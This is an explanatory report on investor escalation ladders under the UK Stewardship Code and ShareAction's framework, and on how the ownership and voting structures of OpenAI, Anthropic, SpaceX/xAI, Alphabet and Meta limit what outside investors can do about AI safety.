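# Investor escalation ladders and private stakes in AI labs

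## Stewardship and the escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly strong steps that an investor can take when a company does not respond adequately to the investor's concerns. The investor typically starts with private meetings and letters, then brings in other shareholders, criticises the company publicly, votes against its directors, and may finally sell its shares. Large institutions use these ladders on issues such as executive pay, board composition and climate plans.

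Some of these institutions now also invest, directly or through funds, in frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Escalation ladders fit these labs poorly because they were developed for companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange and whose shareholders can vote directors out. Several frontier labs are privately held. At others, the founders hold most of the votes, or a nonprofit or a trust appoints directors. An investor who is unhappy with how such a company handles safety may find it has no right to take a particular step. It therefore helps to know what each step involves and which rights it requires.

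### From the beneficiary to the company

The money ultimately belongs to beneficiaries, such as a teacher with a pension. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds are asset owners, institutions that invest for their own beneficiaries. Many asset owners hand some or all of their money to asset managers, firms that invest for clients. The manager then often buys the shares, meets the company and casts the votes. In a private fund, the manager is called the general partner, and an investor who supplies money without running the fund is a limited partner. Other firms sell services to owners and managers. Proxy advisers research company ballots and recommend how to vote, investment consultants help owners choose managers, and engagement providers talk to companies on their clients' behalf.

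Each party in the chain acts for the one before it, and some of what the earlier party wanted is lost in the process. A manager has to combine its clients' differing wishes into one position, a difficulty raised in ShareAction's *Introducing a standardised framework for escalating engagement with companies* (2023). ShareAction, a campaign group that presses investors to take social and environmental harm seriously, warns managers against settling for whatever their least demanding client would accept.

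Looking after other people's money in this way is called stewardship. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets the UK's corporate governance standards, also writes a code for investors. *The UK Stewardship Code 2020* (2020) defines stewardship as the "responsible allocation, management and oversight of capital" for the long-term benefit of clients and beneficiaries. This includes choosing investments and monitoring them, as well as talking to companies.

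Stewardship includes monitoring, engagement and escalation, which are easy to confuse. Monitoring means keeping informed about a company, for example by listening to its results call or going to its roadshow. Engagement means contacting a company to seek a specific change. ShareAction does not count regular meetings as engagement if their purpose is to gather information or maintain the relationship. Escalation means taking more forceful action after the company has not responded adequately. For example, a fund is engaging when it asks a company's chair to publish a safety policy by June. If June passes with no policy and the fund votes against the chair, it has escalated. Escalation depends on the fund having said what it wanted, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the company's response was adequate.

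For *The Influence of the UK Stewardship Code 2020 on practice and reporting*, Tilba, Wilson and colleagues interviewed asset managers and asset owners in 2021 on behalf of the FRC. Most agreed that investors should not record a letter as an engagement if they sent it without expecting a follow-up. They also suspected that other investors did so anyway.

### What the UK Codes ask of investors

The Stewardship Code is voluntary. Investors who sign up apply a set of principles and explain in a public report how they did so, and the FRC judges the quality of the report. Investors also face binding rules, which differ in whether they cover private companies. According to the 2020 Code's annex, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules require asset managers to develop an engagement policy for their listed shares. Pension law is broader and requires occupational schemes to explain their policies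 on engagement and on exercising rights for all their investments. A British pension scheme with an indirect stake in a private lab must therefore explain the policies that cover that stake, but the FCA's engagement rules do not require its asset manager to have one for unlisted shares.

Four of the twelve principles for owners and managers in the 2020 Code deal with pressure on companies. Under Principle 9, signatories engage with issuers (the companies and other bodies whose shares or bonds they hold) to maintain or enhance the value of assets. The examples are ordinary ones: a meeting with the chair or with management, a letter, a word through the company's advisers. Principle 10 covers joint engagement, in which several investors act together. The Codes call it collaborative engagement, and signatories take part in it "where necessary". Principle 11 has the same qualifier:

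> Signatories, where necessary, escalate stewardship activities to influence issuers.

Principle 12 concerns the use of rights, above all the right to vote.

Principle 11 does not set an order of steps. The FRC asked signatories to report how they chose issues and set objectives for escalation, when and why they escalated, and how their practice differed between funds, types of asset and regions. It also asked them to describe the outcomes, including failures, and whether escalation affected a decision to buy, sell or hold. A signatory that went straight from one letter to a sale could satisfy the principle as well as one that wrote letters for five years, so long as each explained its reasons. The FRC has not prescribed an escalation ladder, though people speak of "the" ladder as if a regulator had.

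Principle 12 gives much less guidance for assets that are not traded on a stock exchange. For listed shares, signatories disclose their voting policy, the proportion of shares they voted, their voting records and their reasons for some of the votes, particularly those against the board. For bonds, they explain how they seek changes to contract terms and access to information under trust deeds. The guidance for all other assets is a single sentence, under which signatories report how they exercised their rights and responsibilities where they could.

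The FRC's *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025) is shorter and looser. It reduces the twelve principles for owners and managers to six and moves much of the background into a separate policy document, which signatories need to file only every four years unless something changes. Engagement, collaboration and escalation each had their own principle but now share Principle 3, which refers only to engaging to maintain or enhance the value of assets. Joint engagement is now one possible method, and escalation is a reporting prompt under which signatories explain how and why they escalated "where you have done so" and discuss any progress.

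The change demotes escalation in the headings. The old wording, "where necessary, escalate", implied that escalation would sometimes be necessary, while the new wording is easier for a signatory with nothing to report. But escalation now appears in more places. Signatories also report it when it concerns risks to the whole market (Principle 2), when a vote formed part of it (Principle 4), and when its target was an external manager (Principle 5). The last of these has no counterpart among the four engagement and voting principles of 2020, and it suits an asset owner that never meets the company directly.

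The definition of stewardship changed too. A 2019 consultation draft put value for the economy and society on a level with value for beneficiaries. The 2020 version did not go as far, but it still expected long-term value for clients to lead to "sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". The 2026 definition ends at "long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries". The next paragraph mentions the economy, the environment and society, but as things investors have regard to because beneficiaries' interests depend on them, rather than as things stewardship should benefit.

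The shift means that an investor who wants to press an AI company over harm to the public has to argue from its own clients' interests, but it has a respectable argument for doing so. In the 2026 Code, the FRC describes market-wide and systemic risks as those that investors cannot diversify away, and it expects all asset owners and managers that sign the Code to report on them. A pension fund that owns a slice of nearly every large company could lose more from damage to the rest of its portfolio than it gains from one successful technology company. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported investor body, takes the same view of clients' interests. Its account of overall value, which ShareAction quotes, includes the market value of the entire portfolio and the shared natural, social and institutional assets that economies depend on. In the survey by Tilba and colleagues,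 81% of asset managers named the PRI among the most influential initiatives, and 67% named the Stewardship Code.

The 2026 Code goes slightly further than the 2020 Code on private shares. The 2020 Code lists bonds, real estate and infrastructure as examples of growing asset classes outside listed equity, and the 2026 Code adds private equity. Both contain the same general instruction that investors use whatever resources, rights and influence they have, however they have invested the capital. The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Guidance* (2025), a June draft, includes optional suggestions for reporting on assets other than listed shares. A signatory with a stake in a private lab therefore comes within the Code, but the principles don't list steps for it to take when the lab won't listen.

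### ShareAction's five steps

ShareAction published a full escalation ladder in December 2023, after reviewing the stewardship and sustainability reports of the world's 50 largest asset managers. Most of these managers mentioned escalation, but they generally gave too little detail about how they applied it, how fast they moved and what came of it. ShareAction fears that engagement without consequences becomes a "tea and biscuits" affair, in which the company listens to the investor and carries on as before.

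Its proposal has two parts, a toolkit and a pathway. The toolkit sorts possible actions into five steps of increasing strength, above a base of routine dialogue. The pathway is a timetable in which the manager publishes what it expects of companies in a sector, sets dated milestones, and says how quickly it will escalate if a company misses one.

| Step | Listed shares | Corporate debt |
|---|---|---|
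| Routine dialogue | Regular meetings; clear expectations with dates | The same, plus requests for environmental and social terms in the bond contract |
| 1. Private persuasion | Extra meetings, often with board members; letters to management or the board | The same |
| 2. Broader challenge | Joint meetings and letters; challenges on earnings calls; public statements; criticism in the media | The same |
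| 3. From talk to action | Votes against directors, accounts or pay; votes for shareholder resolutions; filing a resolution; seeking board seats; calling a special meeting; legal action | Refusing the company's request to amend bond terms; calling a bondholder meeting |
| 4. Capital allocation | Smaller holdings; exclusion from funds with a sustainability label; asking an index provider to drop the company | Refusing to buy new debt or take part in refinancing |
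| 5. Last resort | Full sale and exclusion, announced privately or publicly | The same |

The steps differ in kind as well as in strength. In private persuasion, the investor continues the same conversation with the company, but outside the usual schedule, with more senior people and in plainer terms, and the company learns that escalation has begun. In broader challenge, the investor takes the complaint to other investors and then perhaps to the public. Both steps need a willing listener but no legal rights. A shareholder resolution (a proposal that shareholders put to a vote at a company meeting) or a vote against a director, however, depends on rights attached to the share. Capital allocation depends on the company's need for money or its concern for its share price.

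ShareAction recognizes that the last two steps are contentious. Many investors see selling as something that happens after stewardship has ended, and they disagree about whether it achieves anything. ShareAction includes it in the ladder because it believes the threat of exit gives weight to the earlier steps. According to the text, step four also includes refusing to buy newly issued shares, though the table of tools lists such refusal only for debt.

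Managers do not have to take the steps in order. They may skip some because the issue is urgent, a major incident has occurred, or the company has ignored other investors' milder efforts. They may also do so to follow a standing voting policy or to join an engagement that other investors are already running. Milder actions continue alongside stronger ones, so an investor who votes for a resolution can keep signing joint letters. ShareAction regards some of step three as routine and calls voting for suitable social and environmental resolutions basic "stewardship hygiene", which does not require a prior dispute with the company. Joint engagement does not always count as escalation, particularly when the participants do not intend to do anything stronger if it fails.

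ShareAction's sample timetable has intervals of three, nine, six and nine months, so the last step comes 27 months after the missed milestone. The figures are only illustrative, and each manager would set its own for each sector, taking into account annual meetings and refinancing dates. That pace is fast for oil or steel but slow for AI, where a lab may train and release several generations of models in that time. An investor worried about a particular release would have to use the provision for urgent cases or start escalating before there was anything definite to object to.

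ShareAction argues that publishing such a timetable lets companies foresee the consequences of their choices and lets clients compare asset managers. It also hopes that investors will discover that they are asking for the same things. It reports that asset managers object because they want to preserve their relationship with the company and worry about media coverage. ShareAction mostly rejects these objections, replying that a constructive relationship can usually accommodate public action. That seems right for a large listed company, which has to deal with its big shareholders, but less obviously right for a company that chooses its investors and can leave a troublesome one out of the next funding round.

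It is worth remembering who drew this ladder up. ShareAction wants investors to weigh effects on people and the planet as seriously as financial risk and return, which is a more demanding standard than the FRC's in either Code. Investors who share its ladder need not share that aim, and a good many would put the steps in another order. One small British asset manager described its own system to Tilba and colleagues, and it has four levels:

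- Level 1 is the ordinary dialogue around the annual meeting, which every company gets.
- Level 2 means that the manager has found a problem, and it writes, emails or telephones, usually alone.
- Level 3 is the point at which it starts to build a coalition.
- Level 4 is a fixed period in which the company must make the change.

Both ladders move from investors acting alone to acting together, and from open-ended engagement to urgent engagement. The British firm sets a deadline only at the top of its ladder, so a company can talk with it for a long time before facing one. ShareAction wants deadlines to apply from the time the manager publishes its expectations, and it treats a missed deadline as the trigger for every later step.

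Neither scheme offers anything specific to holders of private shares. ShareAction's toolkit covers only listed equity and corporate debt, as ShareAction states at the outset. Its paper discusses private companies only as borrowers. It points out that bondholders can reach private companies that raise money in the debt markets, while stewardship of listed shares cannot.

Several tools in the column for listed shares can't be used at a private company. There is no index provider to lobby and no public earnings call on which to challenge management. There may be annual and special meetings, but how much a minority holder can do with them depends on the company's charter and on contracts. The debt column may be a better guide. A bondholder normally can't vote for directors. It relies on the terms it negotiated before it paid, on the company's need for its consent to change those terms, and on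 its freedom to refuse the next issue. According to ShareAction, a bondholder has the most influence when the debt is first sold, when it can make its money conditional on the company meeting its expectations. An investor in a private funding round is in a similar position, because it can ask for things before it signs that it may never be able to ask for again.

### Which steps asset managers use

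Written escalation ladders are little guide to which steps investors actually take. The best evidence for the UK comes from a study by Tilba and colleagues at Durham University, King's College London and the proxy research firm Minerva Analytics. The FRC commissioned the study in January 2021 and released it on 5 July 2022 with an announcement, *New research shows positive impact of revised Stewardship Code* (2022). The researchers ran a 58-question online survey from 21 July to mid-August 2021 and received 55 complete responses, 51 of them from asset managers. The other four came from asset owners, which were too few for comparison, so the researchers dropped their answers from the survey results. They separately interviewed people at 18 asset managers and nine asset owners.

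The managers reported which escalation tools they had used in the previous one to two years and which they planned to use in the next one to two.

| Tool | Used (%) | Planned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter writing | 90 | 95 |
| Votes against management recommendations | 85 | 90 |
| Collaboration with other investors | 80 | 85 |
| Votes against re-election of directors | 70 | 75 |
| Votes against re-election of the auditor | 55 | 65 |
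| Attendance at the annual meeting in person | 40 | 60 |
| Media statements on the record | 35 | 55 |
| Filing a shareholder resolution | 30 | 45 |
| Media statements off the record | 25 | 40 |
| Representation at the annual meeting by a third party | 15 | 30 |
| Legal action (class action) | 10 | 25 |
| Calling a shareholder meeting | 5 | 20 |

These percentages are approximate because they come from the FRC's online edition of the study, which software converted from the original document without a human check, and its text and tables differ slightly. The text gives 88% for votes against management, while the table gives 85%. The text also ranks collaboration, votes and letters together as the most used tools, while the table puts collaboration third. IR Impact's *Investors adopting more ‘holistic’ approach to engagement, finds FRC survey* (2022), a trade press report from the month the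 study was published, agrees with the text on this ranking.

On the smaller of these disagreements, 88% is probably the exact figure. It corresponds to 45 of the 51 respondents, whereas no number of firms gives 85% (43 firms make 84% and 44 make 86%). Every figure in the table is a multiple of five, and several others (70%, 40%, 30%) are also impossible with 51 answers, which suggests that a person or program estimated them from a bar chart. Letters, votes and collaboration were so close that a few firms' answers determined which came first, so their order matters little.

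The large gaps are too big to come from any plausible misreading of a chart. Nearly all the managers wrote letters and voted against management at least once, and around seven in ten voted against a director. Fewer than a third filed a resolution of their own, and the 5% that called a shareholder meeting amounts to two or three firms. The sharp drop comes where the investor has to set the agenda itself instead of responding to the company's. Voting against a director is easy because the manager has to deal with the ballot every year anyway, whereas filing a resolution or calling a meeting requires it to start a dispute with the company.

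How often managers use each tactic does not follow ShareAction's order very closely. About as many managers had voted against management, which is in step three, as had collaborated with other investors, which is in step two. Public statements are also in step two, but only about a third of managers had made one on the record. Managers seem to prefer quiet or routine tactics to those ranked as mild. The interviews support this. When companies repeatedly ignored concerns, managers typically escalated by sending the chair a letter for circulation to the board, or by meeting with more specialised staff or directors.

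The survey somewhat overstates how much stewardship the industry does, because its respondents surely do more than the average firm. All of them had been among the first applicants to the 2020 Code, in March and April 2021, had agreed to take part in research, and were still waiting to hear whether the FRC would accept them. Neither the researchers nor the FRC knew who had answered, which removes one reason to exaggerate. The column of plans deserves more scepticism than the column of past actions. It shows higher figures for every tool, and the share of managers intending to call a shareholder meeting is four times the share that had called one. The figures also do not measure how hard firms pressed, since a firm that sent one letter counts the same as a firm that sent a thousand, and the list of tools does not include selling.

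The study's findings on obstacles to stewardship are the most relevant to AI companies. About two-thirds of the managers saw no legal or regulatory barrier. Among those who did, some worried that joint engagement could bring them under the rules on investors who act in concert. Interviewees also said that ownership structure could get in the way, particularly at big technology companies, where investors struggled to get meetings and management ignored some shareholder proposals. They found the boards of American companies the hardest to reach. All of these comments were about listed companies, which hold annual meetings where shareholders can vote.

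## Who holds the votes at the frontier labs

The British asset managers who complained in 2021 about ownership structure at technology companies were at least talking about companies that sent them a ballot. An investor in a frontier lab may not get one. People often explain this by calling a lab "private" or "founder-controlled", which runs together four separate conditions. A lab can meet any one of them without the others:

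- Its shares may not trade on an exchange. Holders may still have votes, and large ones sometimes have a seat on the board, but selling is slow and may need the company's permission.
- Its shares may carry no votes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a class of shares that trades every day and has no vote.
- A founder may hold most of the votes. Everyone else can vote on every item and will lose whenever the founder disagrees.
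- A mission body may appoint directors. This is a nonprofit or trust whose job is to protect the lab's stated purpose. Even an investor who bought most of the ordinary shares could not replace the directors it appoints.

Each condition hinders a different step on the escalation ladder. Untraded shares are hard to sell, and voteless shares cannot be used to vote against a director. Where a founder holds a majority of the votes, an investor can vote in protest but cannot win. Where a mission body appoints the board, an investor who wants a director removed has to persuade that body.

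Founders usually get their voting majority through dual-class shares, where one class carries more votes per share than another. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association whose members include large pension funds, argued against these structures in a June letter to SpaceX (CII, 2026). It has supported "one share, one vote" since 1985 because it believes that votes should match the money each holder has at risk and that a single class of voting stock keeps the board accountable to all shareholders. Founders usually reply that they need protection from short-term pressure. Anthropic goes further and argues that its founders are protecting people who own no shares, an argument the council's principle does not directly address.

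### Which labs have listed

Two of the three best-known private labs went public in 2026. The first was Elon Musk's xAI, as part of his rocket and satellite company, SpaceX. SpaceX had acquired xAI with effect from 2 February, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and xAI had bought the social network X the year before. The combined company sold shares to the public in June, according to Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Investors cannot now buy or sell xAI separately, so anyone unhappy with its safety record has to decide whether to hold shares in the whole company, including the rocket business.

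Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

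Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, reported OpenAI's confidential IPO filing in June. OpenAI had not decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while", because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. There was no sign of a listing by December 2026.

A listing gives investors a market price, published accounts and a way to sell, but not everyone can sell at once. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most of Anthropic's existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days. The co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% agreed to wait up to 365 days, though holders can sell about 3.6 billion shares earlier. Investors who bought on the first day of trading could sell that same day, but a venture fund that bought years ago may have to hold its stake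 well into 2027.

Listing also brings in investors who never chose the company. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. Many pension funds would become part-owners through those funds. If they have signed the UK Stewardship Code, they or their managers would also report on their votes at Anthropic.

Listing does not change who controls a company unless the company rewrites its charter, and Anthropic's rewrite did not help outside investors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board's seven seats as they stood in early October. Common shareholders elected two directors, a trust elected four, and investors with voting preferred shares, the kind that venture funds usually buy, elected one. Since the listing, the founders have held a majority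 of the votes for every seat that the trust does not fill. Outside investors seem to have lost the guaranteed seat they had when the company was private.

### What a public benefit corporation is

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company run it for its stockholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned prospective buyers it might delay or abandon business opportunities for this purpose, even when that hurt shareholder value in the near term.

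The legal form changes the reasons directors may act on, but not who chooses them. It gives the public no vote, and only stockholders can sue over how the board balances the competing interests. It helps somewhat when an investor raises safety in a meeting, because a director cannot reply that the law requires the board to put returns first. But a director can also use it against the investor, by answering that the board has weighed all the interests and reached a different view.

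A company can give up its benefit corporation status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, originally a Nevada benefit corporation, had done so in 2024. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, and neither Alphabet nor Meta is a public benefit corporation.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. A recapitalisation completed in October 2025 turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company, plus a warrant for more shares if its value rises far enough. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors shared the remaining 47%.

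These percentages are a poor guide to who controls OpenAI. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove any of them at any time. Microsoft owned slightly more than the Foundation after the recapitalisation but elects no directors. The Foundation would keep its power if its stake shrank, which has probably happened already, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (Eadicicco and Duffy). If the valuation includes the new money, the new investors took about a seventh of the company, and the stake of anyone who did not buy more shares shrank by about a seventh.

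Two state officials have more formal say over OpenAI's governance than its largest investors do. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have opposed the recapitalisation. Delaware's issued a statement of no objection and California's signed a memorandum of understanding, in return for a set of undertakings:

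- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must leave the stockholders' financial interests out of account.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation and can order safeguards, up to halting the release of a model.
- The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors did not also sit on the company's board.
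- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The third undertaking addresses the overlap between the two boards. At the time of the recapitalisation, almost the same people sat on both, so if the Foundation's directors had used their power to dismiss the company's directors, they would largely have been dismissing themselves. Two separate directors make some difference, but they are a small minority of the Foundation's board. The undertaking on safety matters more to an investor because it limits the arguments the investor can make. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the argument that a hasty release would damage share value, so the investor has to argue from the mission instead.

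OpenAI's history shows that the mission body's power is real but fragile. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking any investor. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Investors had no vote on either decision. In 2026 a court rejected Musk's suit challenging OpenAI's change of form because he had brought it too late, though his lawyer planned to appeal.

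If OpenAI lists, its new shareholders probably won't elect its directors. Its filing is confidential, so the share classes it plans to sell are not yet public, but the Foundation's power to appoint directors was central to what OpenAI told the attorneys general. OpenAI would have to reopen those terms to give new shareholders a real say over the board.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's charter combines non-voting shares, founder control and a body responsible for the company's mission. The company has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one.

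| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other holders | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
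| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote comes from Anthropic's Class F share, which carries that percentage however many Class A shares exist, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the newsletter writer thezvi. At most dual-class companies, a founder's votes normally come from shares the founder owns, so the founder's voting power shrinks when the founder sells or the company issues many new shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but they could give away all of their equity and still win every general vote.

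The seven founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides, so any four who agree can settle any general shareholder vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the shares the founders also hold personally, which total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. The company sold about 980 million in its offering, so the founders could outvote all the buyers in the offering even without the Class F share.

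The founders' control can lapse. If fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear without compensation, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Class A holders would then decide the elections for the seats that the Trust does not fill. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year.

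The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's mission body. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors but generally gives it no other vote. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can appoint directors who will.

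Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with that of the New York Times. At the Times, shares held mainly by a family trust elect about 70% of the directors, and public shareholders elect the rest. At Anthropic, the Trust elects four directors and the founders have enough votes to choose the other three, so public shareholders cannot fill any seat against the founders' wishes.

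The Trust's four seats were a majority of the board, but loops records that one was vacant in early October, so the Trust had only three of the six directors. Until it filled the seat, its directors could not outvote the other three if those three voted together. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Stockholders have some power over the Trust, but its extent is hard to determine. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it disclosed a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such power in the pre-listing charter. The charter let the company convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholder. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

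thezvi concludes that, under the structure in place since the listing, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The employees vote through Class E shares, which they hold roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. On this reading, insiders hold the check on the Trust. A pension fund that thought the trustees too timid or too strict could write to them but could not start the process of overruling them. The Trust's majority also looks weaker than its number of seats suggests, since it lasts only as long as the founders and employees accept it.

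Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's requirements on independent directors. KSL traces this to the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominations and governance committee. Investors often take complaints about a board's composition to such a committee.

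Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic but have almost no votes. At the offering price, each stake was worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion in total. In March 2025, before the listing, The New York Times reported from court documents that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no votes or board seat. Both companies now hold Class N shares, which generally become voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer, such as an index fund, acquires them.

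Amazon's own shareholders therefore gain little by asking it to vote differently at Anthropic. The commercial relationship may matter more. According to thezvi, Anthropic plans to spend about $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, so both companies are major suppliers to it as well as shareholders.

### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. investingLive (2026) reported from the original May filing that Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes. The June offering will have reduced that by only about a percentage point, because the new shares carry one vote each.

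Musk could still control SpaceX's board if his share of the total vote fell below half. Class B holders elect a majority of the directors by themselves, so he can choose that majority as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. Both classes vote together on the remaining directors, and he currently has enough votes to elect them too.

Some of Musk's votes come from shares he has not yet earned. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted him a billion Class B shares that vest only if the company reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. In March it added about 302 million more, which depend on market value and on building enormous data centres away from Earth. He can vote all of these shares before they vest, which gives him about 13 billion votes and strengthens his control even if the targets are never met.

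It is nearly impossible to fire Musk at SpaceX or make other significant changes to the company without his support, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. He has had less protection at Tesla, his publicly traded carmaker, where shareholders have sued repeatedly and activists have called for his dismissal.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had about 52% of the votes according to the company's filings for 2025. They hold most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and do not trade. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class C shares carry none. Neither founder has a majority alone, so outside shareholders could in principle win a vote if the two disagreed.

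Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta that year, also through shares with ten votes each, so he doesn't need other shareholders' agreement. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times points out that the company had spent years resisting shareholders who raised such concerns at its annual meetings. All of Meta's shareholders bear the cost, including those who voted for Meta to address the concerns.

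Musk, Zuckerberg and Alphabet's founders don't answer to a body charged with protecting a mission, so in that respect their companies are easier for an investor to understand than OpenAI or Anthropic. Shareholders can vote on directors and proposals, and everyone can see how the independent holders voted, but the founders can ignore the result.

### The labs compared

The table is current as of December 2026. An "ordinary investor" holds the class of share that outside investors normally buy and has no special contract with the company.

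| Lab | Who elects directors | What an ordinary investor may vote on | Do the shares trade publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all of them | Not directors; only matters on which the law or the charter gives stockholders a vote | No; filed confidentially in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders' 50.1% decides the other three | The three other directors and general shareholder proposals, with 49.9% of the votes shared among all Class A holders | Yes, since November 2026 |
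| SpaceX (xAI) | Class B holders, in practice Musk, elect a majority; both classes together elect the rest | The remaining directors and general proposals, against roughly 84% of votes held by Musk | Yes, since June 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Class A and Class B holders together; the two founders have about 52% of the votes | All directors and proposals with Class A shares; nothing with Class C, except where the law requires it | Yes; Class A and Class C |
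| Meta | All shareholders together; Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | All directors and proposals | Yes; Class A |

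## Private dialogue and letters

An investor needs no legal rights to seek a private meeting or send a letter, so it can try either at any of these five companies, including those where its vote changes nothing. Success depends on whether the people at the company have a reason to act on what the investor says.

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman divided people's responses to a disappointing organisation into exit (leaving) and voice (staying and trying to change it). Every step on an escalation ladder short of selling is voice, and private dialogue is its quietest form. Hirschman thought exit and voice can reinforce each other, because an organisation pays more attention to a complaint from someone who could leave. He also thought they can undercut each other, because people who can easily leave may not bother to complain.

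### Why a company might give way

A company may concede because the investor has told it something useful, for instance that large customers are asking how it tests its models. It may want to keep the investor's goodwill because it will need money or support later. Or it may expect the investor to escalate if it refuses.

A company concedes to an investor when conceding would do it less harm than the investor's next step, after multiplying the harm of that step by the chance of it happening. Suppose an investor asks a lab to delay a release until outsiders have tested the model. If the delay would do the lab 10 units of harm and a public campaign would do 40, the lab agrees when it thinks the chance of a campaign is above 25%. At 30%, the expected harm from refusing is 12 units, so the lab accepts the delay. It goes ahead with the release if it sees only a 10% chance, because the expected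 harm is then 4 units.

A private letter's influence depends on how likely the lab thinks the investor is to campaign against it. An investor will struggle to raise that estimate, however stern its letter, if it has never campaigned against anyone or would lose more from a campaign than it could gain.

The harm a step does also depends on what might follow it. Suppose the investor starts with a letter, then criticizes the lab publicly, then votes against directors. The lab loses 8 from public criticism alone. It sees a 70% chance of criticism if it ignores the letter and a 50% chance of a hostile vote if it ignores the criticism. It can still give way after the criticism, and would lose the same 10 by doing so.

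| Harm from a hostile vote | What the lab does once criticised | Cost to the lab once criticised | Average cost of ignoring the letter | Answer to the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40: directors could lose their seats | Concedes, because a 50% chance of losing 40 is worse than losing 10 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 12.6 | Concedes |
| 5: founders control the result, but a protest vote is embarrassing | Holds out | 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 | 7.35 | Refuses |
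| 0: there is no vote | Holds out | 8 | 5.6 | Refuses |

The investor sends the same letter in all three cases and is equally likely to follow it with criticism. The cases differ only in the vote, which comes two steps after the letter. If there is no vote, the lab would refuse even if it were certain that criticism would follow, because criticism would hurt it less than the delay would. If the founders control the result, the lab would concede only if it were more than 95% sure that criticism would follow. Founder control therefore weakens private letters as well as votes, even though an investor needs no voting rights to write a letter.

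These numbers are invented, and few boards make such calculations, but the same pattern appears in a formal model in *Soft Shareholder Activism* (Levit, 2018). In the model, an investor sends a private message to a board, which then decides whether to change the company's course. The investor can then sell, do nothing or start a costly public campaign, which succeeds only if other shareholders believe the change is in their interest.

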